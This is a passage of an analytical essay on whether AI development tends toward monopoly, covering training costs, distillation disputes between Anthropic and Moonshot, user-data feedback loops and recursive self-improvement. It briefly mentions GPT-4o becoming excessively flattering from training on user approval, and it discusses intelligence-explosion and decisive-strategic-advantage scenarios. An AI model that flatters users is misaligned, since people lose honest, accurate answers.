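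Vertical integration means that one company owns several stages of production. A model developer can integrate with the suppliers of its chips and cloud computing, or with the products people use to reach its model. In early 2024 Nvidia supplied an estimated 98 percent of the graphics chips in data centres, while Google designed its own chips and Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, which was developing competing models, could use this position to strangle OpenAI. Google and Microsoft have also put their models into email and office software, so a rival has to persuade people to leave a program they already have open. Integration can also lower prices by removing a layer of profit margins, and it makes a company more willing to invest in equipment that only one partner can use.

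A shortage of computing power can hold back a developer that has already built a good model. Within days of releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped registering new users because it lacked the capacity to serve them, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a legal scholar, accept that training is expensive and answering a request is cheap, but deny that this makes AI a natural monopoly. Their first reason is the size of the market. They use a speculative figure of around $1 billion for the cost of training GPT-5. Answering users' requests cost OpenAI about $5 billion a year, and they expected its 2025 revenue to exceed $13 billion. On these numbers, a second, similar developer would raise the total cost by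 17 percent, from $6 billion to $7 billion.

A single supplier would still cost $6 billion rather than $7 billion, a saving of about 14 percent, so the cost function remains subadditive and the industry passes the formal test for natural monopoly. But Goldstein and Salib show that passing this test matters less than the term "natural monopoly" suggests. A saving of that size will not protect a monopolist from a rival whose product some customers prefer, and they think customers do have such preferences. One person finds Claude's manner less irritating than ChatGPT's, another uses one model for mathematics and a different one for code, and some customers will pay for both.

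They also compare AI with a ping-pong ball factory that reaches capacity, after which a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first. This analogy is weaker because a developer can copy a trained model to a new data centre almost for free, so the model itself never reaches capacity. A rival would also have to rent data centres.

Next, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly as researchers find better training methods. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI that it halves every eight months. A follower that matches the leader's model after 16 months has waited through two halvings, so it pays

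(1/2)^(16/8) = (1/2)² = 1/4

of what the leader paid. If laying railway track had become cheaper at that rate in the nineteenth century, Goldstein and Salib say, a competitor could soon have built a second line and competed on price.

How much a developer saves by following depends on how long it waits. Goldstein and Salib say that matching the best model six months late is cheap, but the same formula, in which costs halve every eight months, gives 59 percent of the original cost after six months. Falling costs alone make it cheap to catch up only for developers who wait a year or more. DeepSeek beat this trend with its V3 model, which outperformed GPT-4 about 21 months after GPT-4's release and cost just over $5 million to train, compared with $100 million for GPT-4. Halving every eight months would have reduced the cost only to about $16 million. The $5 million excludes the research that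 preceded the training, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek published.

The last step concerns how slowly ability rises with computing power. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's error in predicting text falls as a power law of the computing power used to train it. If L is the error and C here stands for computing power, L is proportional to C^(−0.05) when the developer divides its computing power well between model size and data. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power then has an error of

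(1/10)^(−0.05) = 10^0.05 ≈ 1.12

times the leader's, or about 12 percent more. By the same formula, halving the error would take about a million times as much computing power. A leader can therefore spend ten times as much as its rivals and have only a slightly better model to show for it. The exponent dates from 2020, however, and comes from models much smaller than today's. It describes the first stage of training and says nothing about the later training on mathematics and code that has produced many recent gains.

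Goldstein and Salib conclude that whoever builds the best model can charge monopoly prices only briefly, and only for tasks that no open-weight model can do. They add that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which had looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017 because it had the money, the computing power and the invention that language models are built on.

### Whether a small gap in ability matters to customers

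An extra 12 percent of error is a poor guide to how much less a model is worth. Some error is unavoidable, since no model can know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose next, so the weaker model's avoidable error is more than 12 percent higher. Customers also buy finished work, not text prediction. If the leading model can finish a long programming job and its rival fails near the end, the customer may value the leader's work at its full price and the rival's at almost nothing.

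Prices give some evidence that buyers value the most capable models. UBS estimates that Chinese models typically cost 10 to 20 percent as much as foreign ones, which implies that many customers pay five to ten times more for a model that leads by months on average across benchmarks. Some of that premium may be for data security, reliable service or an existing contract. But if customers thought near-frontier models were just as good for their purposes, Anthropic could hardly have multiplied its revenue while cheap alternatives were available to download.

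The premium supports a business at the frontier, but more than one company may be able to earn it. Several companies have held the lead in turn, and a customer who insists on the best model today may switch when another becomes the best. Small leads would produce a lasting monopoly only if the same developer kept gaining them.

### Whether rising budgets leave room for rivals

Goldstein and Salib's figures allow a rough estimate of how many developers the market can support. A developer with $13 billion in revenue has $8 billion left after paying $5 billion to answer requests. If prices hold and each competitor must spend $1 billion on a model, eight companies could share that $8 billion and break even.

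The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a fixed cost. Developers also pay for researchers and trial runs, and Korinek and Vipra caution that published training costs usually cover only the final run. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies lose money and attribute the losses mostly to investment in research and growth. But a company that stopped doing research would soon fall behind, so this spending is an annual fixed cost of staying at the frontier. If it came to $4 billion, the same market would support two companies instead of eight.

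The number of developers the market has room for can rise or fall as fixed costs and the money available to cover them grow. If fixed costs triple each year while that money only doubles, a market with room for eight developers will have room for about five after one year, three or four after two, and two after three. If both triple, there is still room for eight. Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that nobody could tell which would grow faster. So far revenue has roughly kept up with the old threefold trend in spending. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, around three times its quarterly average for 2025. It is less clear whether revenue will keep up with current spending. Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion are 11 times its annualised revenue in October, so it is counting on much more growth.

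Followers' budgets rise too. Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on a model today and its budget has been tripling every year. Its model of 16 months ago cost about $230 million, and a follower can now match that model for a quarter of the price, or $58 million. This is only 6 percent of the leader's current budget, so following can stay cheap relative to leading. But the follower's bill also triples every year, and within four years it would approach $5 billion. Few universities or start-ups could pay that, though governments and companies like Alibaba could.

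### How far following depends on distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek used text from its own R1 model to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A follower can do the same with a rival's model by sending it many questions and training on the answers. The follower then doesn't need some of the expert examples and experiments that the rival paid for. The leader can try to stop this, so a follower that relies on distillation is in a weaker position than Goldstein and Salib's argument suggests.

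The main dispute is between Anthropic and Moonshot. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said that laboratories routinely and legitimately use distillation on their own models, but objected to the breach of its terms and regional restrictions. It counted over 3.4 million exchanges by Moonshot, aimed at skills such as reasoning, programming and the use of software tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data*.

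The accusation became a diplomatic matter after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. On several benchmarks it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and trailed only the newest American flagship models, at a fraction of their price. Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, then alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

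Outside researchers disagreed about the evidence. The Insider described a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. It also described a statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that K3 did this in a significant share of answers. K3's training data therefore probably included text written by Claude. But such text circulates on the internet, and the model's name for itself does not show how the text got into the data or how much it helped. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), other researchers said there was no evidence for the distillation claims, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

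In September Anthropic made a different allegation in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It said that over ten days of observation Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, presented Claude's answers as its own, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. NDTV Profit reported in *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* that users did not know Claude was answering them. But Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether Moonshot had told them, according to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. Moonshot declined to comment. Shortly before, China's Commerce Ministry had said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis".

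Relaying a request differs from distillation because the follower has not learned to produce the answer. As 林 points out, a customer who judges Kimi by a relayed answer is partly judging Claude. Tests on K3's downloadable weights avoid this problem, so they are better evidence of what Moonshot can build.

Nearly all the numbers come from Anthropic, which sells a competing product and was preparing to list its shares. Even if its figures for how much Moonshot copied are accurate, they don't show how much Moonshot needed to copy. A rough calculation suggests that distillation cannot replace most of the training. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 words, they would total 16 billion words, less than 1 percent of the 1.87 trillion on which Google trained one of its language models by 2023. But programming sessions can be much longer, and a small amount of expert reasoning may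 be worth more than a lot of ordinary text. Distillation therefore probably helps most in post-training, and the follower must still pay for its own broad first stage of training.

A better test would be whether the lag grows when leaders cut off access to their models. If Chinese developers stay about seven months behind after Anthropic and OpenAI have closed the fraudulent accounts, the methods that Goldstein and Salib describe are enough to keep them close. If they fall further behind, distillation was a large part of what kept them close. A leader that keeps its best model private would provide a more extreme test, since rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query.

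### Which remedies act on which force

Competition policy has no single remedy for all these forces. The table matches each force with the main proposals in Korinek and Vipra's 2023 and 2024 papers and in Narechania and Sitaraman's work.

| Force | Proposed remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| High training costs | Regulate the leader's prices, quality and terms of access like a utility's, or fund a public competitor | Price controls may discourage research, and a public developer must compete for scarce engineers and chips |
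| User data | Require companies to share data, or to keep data from different products apart | Sharing can conflict with privacy law |
| Inertia | Common technical standards, and subscriptions that cover several developers' models | Easier switching does not make training cheaper for a new entrant |
| Vertical integration | Stronger merger control, scrutiny of exclusive cloud contracts, equal access for rivals | Separating companies can also remove real savings |
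| AI that speeds up AI research | Require disclosure of research and quick access to the best tools | The same access may spread dangerous capabilities |

Some of these proposals conflict. Utility regulation leaves one company supplying the market and limits what it can do with that position, whereas public funding for rivals makes sense only if competition is possible and worth paying for. Goldstein and Salib oppose utility regulation in particular. They argue that because experts disagree about which research will succeed, it is better to let many companies make large bets than to have a government choose the standard. They also think a temporary lead gives companies a reason to invest, much as a patent does, and that for now the best response to market power in AI may be to do nothing.

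That advice is about prices, quality and innovation. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and compete so hard that they keep only 1 percent as profit, yet are still immensely powerful. An antitrust authority might not object to such a market, even though four companies would set the rules for systems that much of the economy depended on.

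Measures against distillation have the opposite effect from most items in the table. By telling American developers to guard their models, Washington may protect their investment, but it also hinders the fast followers that keep the developers' prices down. China's Commerce Ministry has accused the United States of trying to monopolise the industry, according to 林. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to many AI developers, defended learning from other models but said that anyone who broke a contract or violated privacy in doing so should be held responsible.

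## Whether user data gives the leader a lasting advantage

Lee built his case on the data feedback loop, in which users generate data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users. This loop can work without tipping the market. A lead grows by itself only if the leader's extra data improves the product enough to attract a share of new users, and so of new data, larger than the leader's share of the data collected so far. If its share of new users is smaller, the follower gradually closes the gap, even while the leader has more users.

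### How steep the learning curve has to be

A simple learning curve shows where the threshold lies. Let a product's error be

error = D^(−b)

where D is the amount of data and b measures how much more data helps. If a leader has ten times as much data as its follower, the follower's error is 10^b times the leader's. With b at 0.1, the follower makes 1.26 times as many errors. With b at 0.5, it makes 3.16 times as many.

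How many users the leader gains depends on how strongly people respond to quality. Suppose a product with half its rival's error attracts 16 times as many new users, and that in general the ratio of new users is the fourth power of the ratio of the follower's error to the leader's. At the low b, the error ratio is 1.26, so the leader attracts 1.26⁴, or about 2.5, times as many new users as the follower. It has ten times as much old data but receives only 2.5 times as much new data, so its proportional lead in data shrinks. At the high b, the error ratio is 3.16, so the leader attracts about 100 times as many new users, and its lead grows until the follower has almost none.

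More generally, if the ratio of new users equals the ratio of errors raised to the power k, a leader with R times the data attracts R^(bk) times as many new users. This is more than R only if bk is greater than 1.

In their scaling research, Kaplan and colleagues estimated b at about 0.095 for general text, close to the low case. At that slope, the loop would run away only if k were above 10, meaning that halving the error multiplied new users by more than a thousand. Customers could be that sensitive when a small drop in error decides whether a long job succeeds, but they are probably much less sensitive when asking everyday questions.

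The formula also leaves out money. More users bring in more revenue, which pays for computing power and researchers, so a leader's product may improve as its audience grows even if its user data is worthless. A correlation between audience and quality therefore can't show that user data improves the product. A better test would be to train the same model on different amounts of user data, with the same computing power and methods, and compare the quality of the results. Developers can run this experiment on their own user data, but outsiders usually can't.

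### What happens when a follower can sell at a loss

A follower with a worse product can cut its price to win users and collect their data. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models this as competition between an incumbent and an entrant over infinitely many periods. Each product has a starting value plus f(N), the value the firm has added by learning from N earlier periods of sales. In each period the firms set prices, and every customer buys the better deal. A firm may sell below cost because the data it gains will make its product more valuable later.

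The entrant wins if its product, leaving learning aside, is better than the incumbent's by at least

Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δ^j [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)]

where I stands for the incumbent, E for the entrant, and the sum runs over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that firms give to the next period relative to the present one. Δ is therefore a weighted average of the incumbent's advantage from data, now and in the future, when one compares a future in which the incumbent always wins with one in which the entrant does.

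The firm that wins one period gets all the new data, so it also wins every later period. Even so, an entrant with less data can win if it learns faster or can keep learning for longer. Even if the two products were equally good before any learning, the entrant wins when data would eventually make its product more valuable than the incumbent's and both firms give enough weight to the future.

Falling returns to data also help the entrant when both firms have the same learning curve. Suppose that each period of sales adds one point of value up to a limit of ten, that δ is 0.9, and that the incumbent is three periods of sales ahead. If the entrant has had no sales, Δ is 1.8, so its product must be 1.8 points better to win. If the entrant has had four periods of sales, 1.2 points are enough. If it has had seven, it needs only 0.6 points, because the incumbent has less left to learn as it approaches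 the limit.

A firm may also need a minimum amount of data before its product improves at all. Hagiu and Wright show that if neither firm has reached that minimum, an advance that brings both closer to it increases the incumbent's advantage, because its head start becomes useful sooner. The same general progress in AI could therefore help the leader in a young field, such as robotics, and the follower in a mature one.

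Pricing also complicates the proposal to make incumbents share their data. An entrant that expects to receive the data later has less reason to sell cheaply now, which lets the incumbent charge more in the meantime. Hagiu and Wright find that customers can end up worse off overall if the entrant's product, leaving aside what data adds, is much better than the incumbent's but not quite good enough to win.

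The model exaggerates how completely one firm wins, since real customers split their spending among several AI developers. It also assumes a firm can learn only from its own customers unless a law forces the other firm to share its data.

### Whether rivals can get the data elsewhere

*Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024), a survey of the economic literature, identifies companies' ability to trade data with each other as a key factor in whether market power arises and persists. It considers separate markets for training data, input data and the predictions that AI produces. For a system that reads medical scans, the training data would be thousands of old scans with known diagnoses, the input data a new patient's scan, and the prediction a diagnosis. If a rival can buy similar old scans, having its own collection saves the leader money but does not keep the rival out. Even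 a company with excellent training data may depend on a hospital for new patients' scans.

*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (Abbott and Marar, 2025) argues that access to data is not currently a barrier, because developers can get training data from open or commercial sources. *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) describes data as a way for dominant technology companies to extend their power, and warns that authorities can miss the harm if they examine one market at a time. Whether data is a barrier depends partly on the kind of data. A developer can license newspaper archives or pay people to write examples, but Google has little reason to sell OpenAI the record of what people ask Gemini.

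Such records help only if they show the developer how to improve. Hagiu (2024), in his lecture slides *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, gives Google's search engine as a rare case of a naturally strong loop, because use clearly reveals what people want and the learning is fully automatic. Hagiu and Wright also cite Schaefer and colleagues (2018), who found that search results improve with more data on earlier searches. A conversation with a chatbot often leaves it unclear whether the answer was right. Developers therefore ask users to choose between two answers or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but many users won't make the effort.

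Hagiu thinks unique customer data is rare, and that rivals can usually overcome an incumbent's data advantage with other data, better algorithms or open-source models. He contrasts this with Craigslist, an American classified advertising site that earned about $660 million in 2021 with 50 employees. Buyers go there because sellers do, and a rival can't buy those users from a data supplier.

### From scraped text to practice environments

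The first large language models learned mostly from public text scraped from the internet. Companies with few users could scrape it too, so training them depended much less on user data than Lee's account of deep learning suggested. Since late 2024, reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks, has become much more important.

For example, engineers might build an environment that contains a faulty program and a set of tests that only a corrected program will pass. The model tries to repair the program many times, writing out a long chain of reasoning each time. At first only a few attempts succeed. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely, and the process continues with other problems. These attempts produce new training data even if the developer has no customers.

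Goldstein and Salib conclude that user data is "to a first approximation, irrelevant" to this kind of training. They think the scarce input is skill at devising good problems and rewards. A rival can hire people with that skill, so a lead in training environments is easier to overcome than exclusive access to data from a billion users.

They also argue that extra user data brings diminishing benefits and probably does harm beyond some point. Their example is from April 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o model became excessively flattering, which they take as a sign of too much training on users' preferences. But the example only shows that approval is a poor measure of quality. Other data, such as records of whether a repaired program worked, might remain useful in much larger amounts.

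The revenue figures partly support Goldstein and Salib, since ChatGPT's larger audience did not keep OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. However, Anthropic may have benefited from a narrower feedback loop if records of professional work are more useful for training than everyday conversations.

### Records of work, company data and personal memory

The best argument today that user data gives the leader a lasting advantage is that this data may come to resemble training environments. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, often by using other software. When an agent changes a customer's computer program, the program's tests pass or fail, and the programmer keeps or deletes the change. The record contains a realistic problem, an attempt to solve it and evidence of whether the attempt worked, which engineers would otherwise have to create. An AI developer with many agents in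 use would also see where they fail and could build new environments around those failures.

Such records meet Hagiu's conditions for a strong loop, since the signal is clear and software can collect it automatically. The steepness of the learning curve is uncertain because developers rarely publish how much they gain from their customers' work. Rivals may also get some of the benefit through distillation.

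Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that user data could matter again as reinforcement learning spreads to physical work. They imagine a model that learns an electrician's job by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands. They doubt this would count as user data, and ask who would pay whom. The answer strongly affects the loop. If a developer pays electricians to demonstrate repairs, any rival with enough money can do the same. But if electricians pay the developer for advice and let it keep the recordings, the company with the most customers gets the most recordings and earns money from collecting them.

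Many businesses will not want their work to improve a product that their competitors can also buy. Hagiu describes customised language models, such as those in ChatGPT Enterprise, that improve as a company's employees use them but don't pass the data, or what they learn from it, to the general model. Hagiu and Wright call this within-user learning. A smart thermostat learns one household's preferences in the same way, but Google Maps mostly learns across users, since every driver's journey improves the traffic forecast for the others.

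Within-user learning makes a product harder to leave but no better for people who haven't joined. Private company data and an assistant's memory of a person's projects, family and writing style can therefore help a leader keep its existing customers without attracting new ones. The strength of this effect depends partly on how the assistant stores what it has learned. A user can copy written notes to a rival service in minutes, but can't easily transfer changes to a model's weights. Hagiu also notes that a right to move one's data is hard to apply to activity logs, because they contain the provider's data as well as the user's.

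The risk of tipping is greater when a product learns both from each user and from its users as a group. Because the product's memory of them will tie users to their choice, they have to consider which product will improve most over the years, and that depends on what other people choose. Hagiu and Wright show that this creates a coordination problem even if the products are free and users can switch at any time. If everyone expects the incumbent to stay popular, it can keep its position against a better product. They think Google's search engine probably benefits from this effect. An assistant that remembers its users and also trains on their conversations would learn in both ways, though the effect would be weak if it learned little from the conversations.

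### Data from factories and robots

Public text may run out, which would make other data sources more valuable. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cites an Epoch AI estimate that leading American companies may exhaust high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Luong argues that China could then gain an advantage from the data its factories, delivery networks and robots produce. Chen's Reuters report on the paper, *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead, US advisory body warns*, uses the phrase "self-reinforcing competitive advantage".

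One of Luong's two loops involves software. Chinese developers release open-weight models cheaply or for free, other people adapt them, and the developers build on the results. By the end of 2025, people had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, and DeepSeek claimed that one of the derivatives it had made could outperform OpenAI's o1-mini. This loop differs from Lee's because much of what the developers get back is published models and methods, which American developers can also use.

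The other loop is in the physical economy. A factory adapts a small open-weight model to inspect its products, the inspections generate data, and the data improves the model. Small models need much less computing power than frontier ones, so American restrictions on advanced chip sales to China do little to slow this loop. In Luong's example, a factory in Guangdong used AI and high-definition cameras to improve its inspections. Equipment repair rates fell by 20 percent, and the factory saved more than a million renminbi (about $140,000) a year.

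The Guangdong case shows that AI can pay for itself in a factory. It doesn't show that the factory's data improved models used elsewhere, or that each round of improvement made the next one easier. Most of Luong's other evidence is about conditions that would favour the loop, including China's manufacturing base, its networks of connected sensors, its subsidies for adopting AI, and accounting rules that let companies record data as an asset. Luong therefore writes cautiously that the combination "could create a durable advantage".

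Some of Luong's evidence counts against a Chinese advantage in data. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, wrote in April 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered" and a leading bottleneck for its models. The robotics companies AgiBot and Fourier have published training data that foreign rivals can also use. Luong also cites a RAND estimate that 93 percent of worldwide visits to language models' websites in August 2025 went to American models, so if consumer data were decisive, it would favour American companies.

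The physical loop still deserves attention because robots have no equivalent of the internet's text, so additional data could help them more than it helps a chatbot. To test this, researchers could train the same robot model on data from ten, 100 and 1,000 factories, then try each version in a factory that supplied none of the data. A large improvement from 100 to 1,000 would support Luong's argument. If the model improved only in the factories that supplied data, that would be within-user learning, and a new customer would have little reason to prefer the leader.

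### Whether data can move between companies and countries

China's data is divided among companies, but Lee's tenfold estimate of the country's advantage treated it as if one developer could use it all. Luong reports that China's data security law limits what super-apps such as WeChat and Alipay can share with other developers. Competing manufacturers also have their own reasons to keep production data private. The Chinese government is trying to reduce these divisions through a national platform for registering public data and through funding for large open datasets.

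Moving data between countries is harder still. Data localisation laws require companies to keep certain data in the country where they collected it, and other laws set conditions on sending it abroad. China restricts outbound transfers, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation limits transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to China. Luong also thinks China has an advantage, because Chinese developers can learn from what people around the world upload to Hugging Face, while foreign developers have little access to Chinese data.

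The learning curve can be used to estimate roughly how much such barriers raise a company's error. If a company loses the 40 percent of its worldwide data that comes from a rival bloc, its error is multiplied by (1/0.6)^b, an increase of about 5 percent if b is 0.1 and 29 percent if b is 0.5. Localisation therefore matters little where the loop is weak, but where the loop is strong, localisation stops a leader in one bloc from using its data to improve its product for customers in the other. Each bloc could then tip towards its own winner while the world market stayed divided.

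But data can benefit people abroad even if it never leaves the country. In federated learning, a company trains copies of its model inside several countries, sends back only the changes to the weights, and combines them into one model. Open-weight models cross borders even more easily. When an American cloud company runs DeepSeek's R1, its customers benefit from whatever the model learned from data kept in China.

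## Whether AI that improves AI could put one developer out of reach

Unlike Lee's data loop, an intelligence feedback loop can run without customers, because a developer can use its best model to help design the next one even if that model is unreleased. If each model speeds up research enough, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival could catch up.

### From Good's machine to Korinek and Vipra's market leader

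The mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965, in a passage that Marcus reprints in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good was comparing machines with people, and he did not discuss in that passage whether one developer would own such a machine or several would have one at about the same time.

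In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. Whether anyone gains one depends heavily on how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to superintelligence, compared with the leading project's head start over the next. If that transition takes days, the leader will finish it before a rival a few months behind has begun, whereas several projects will probably go through a decades-long transition at the same time.

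The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 over whether self-improving AI could put one team out of reach. Yudkowsky thought one team might find the key insights and build an AI that improved itself far beyond everyone else's. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements that different teams would find, sell and copy, so that the whole field would speed up together. The answer depends largely on whether ability comes from a few deep ideas that one team can keep to itself or from thousands of parts that no team can make alone.

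Language models have so far fit Hanson's picture better, since 16 laboratories surpassed the original GPT-4 within 20 months. The essay *Foom & Doom 1* replies that the dangerous kind of AI will not be a language model. Citing the human brain as proof that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists, it predicts that someone will discover this core and that a much more powerful and efficient AI will then appear suddenly in one place. If that is right, measurements of today's developers are nearly useless for predicting who will win. But the brain proves only that such efficiency is physically possible, not that a single team will find it first and keep it secret.

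In Korinek and Vipra's economic version of the loop, existing kinds of AI are enough, because they already help with programming. A laboratory with better internal models than its competitors should therefore make faster progress on its next model. It may keep pulling further ahead until it dominates the market, as long as further progress does not become difficult too quickly. Good's explosion is the limiting case, in which the model improves itself without human help. In 2024 they had only modest evidence that the loop had begun, which was Google's announcement that AI was generating more than a quarter of its new code.

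### Why the shape of growth matters more than the lead in months

Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader on the same path, and capability doubles every four months. The follower is always one doubling behind, so the leader will still be twice as capable in ten years, as it is today.

Growth could also be hyperbolic, meaning that each improvement brings the next one forward by so much that the curve heads for infinity on a particular date. The simplest example is

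A = 1/(T − t)

where A is capability, t is the time in months and T is the date on which the formula breaks down. The follower's capability is 1/(T − t + 4), so the leader is 1 + 4/(T − t) times as capable.

| Months until the leader's limit | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |

The follower is four months behind in every row, yet it falls from three-quarters of the leader's capability to a fifth. If percentage growth slows instead, the ratio between them shrinks. For example, if capability rises from zero by the same amount each month, a leader with the same four-month lead is 1.5 times as capable as the follower after a year, but only 1.09 times as capable after four years.

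A one-off speed-up increases the leader's advantage by a limited amount. If the leader is four months ahead and the doubling time falls from four months to two for both developers, its advantage rises from twofold to fourfold and stays there. Evidence that AI has sped up research is therefore not enough to show that the leader will keep pulling away.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a test that separates these cases. They hold the number of researchers and computing power fixed, and calculate how much the rate of improvement rises when the level of the technology rises by 1 percent. If the rate rises by less than 1 percent, growth gradually fizzles out. If it rises by exactly 1 percent, growth is exponential, and if it rises by more, the technology is in what they call a self-sustaining acceleration. In the hyperbolic example,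 the rate of improvement is A², so a 1 percent rise in A raises it by about 2 percent.

### What the simple model leaves out

No developer could follow the hyperbolic curve to its end, because a developer has to train, test and deploy a model before its researchers can use it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for this by adding a delay between an improvement in capability and the faster research that results. If the delay is two months, the fivefold lead in the last row could not arise as the formula describes, because most of the improvement would have to feed back into research within weeks.

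Computing power may also run out. Suppose this stops the leader from improving one month before its limit, when it is five times as capable as the follower. Two months later it is three times as capable, and after four months the follower has caught up, so the leader has to use its advantage before then.

A ceiling need not be the same height for everyone. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power to make use of them:

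capability = min(A, K) × K

where A is now algorithmic efficiency and K is computing power. Once AI researchers have made good algorithms plentiful, capability stops at K². A developer with twice the computing power ends up four times as capable, even if its rival automated research first. Cunningham and colleagues constructed the formula to exaggerate a real finding by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), that past algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large training runs. The closer the truth is to this extreme, the more the outcome depends on chips, and on the export controls discussed in "Whether national borders keep the market divided".

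The follower's fixed delay of four months is another simplification. To stay within a factor of two of the leader on the hyperbolic curve, a follower could be at most 12 months behind when the leader is 12 months from its limit, and at most one month behind when the leader is one month away. The follower would have to imitate faster and faster, which may be possible because its own AI is also improving, and AI that can do research can presumably also reconstruct somebody else's research. Stealing the leader's weights would be quicker still. It would bring the follower level with the leader that day, though a follower with fewer chips would soon fall behind again.

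### How strong the loop was in 2026

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several different things, as Cunningham and Parker Whitfill point out in a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, which already exists. Others reserve the term for growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human involvement. Fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate, because good ideas may become harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them.

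To estimate whether the loop sustains itself, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities and check whether the result is greater than one:

return to research × research gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the return to research at about one, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure the last quantity with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which multiplying computing power by about 2.7 has typically added 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. The middle quantity must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition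 if switching models had made its research 15 percent more productive.

The actual gain was probably less than 15 percent a point. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 was 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain multiplies productivity by 4^(1/16) per point, an increase of about 9 percent. A gain of 15 percent a point would have made staff more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

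Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical, and thinks the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The difference may come largely from how much one trusts Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains come to only 2 to 4 percent a point, so the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

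Cunningham and colleagues also cite a figure that points the opposite way. Ho (2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency is improving tenfold a year once all stages of development are counted. Using that estimate instead of the tripling raises the return to research from one to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to roughly 7 percent a point, so 9 percent is enough to pass it. However, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs are growing faster than threefold, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

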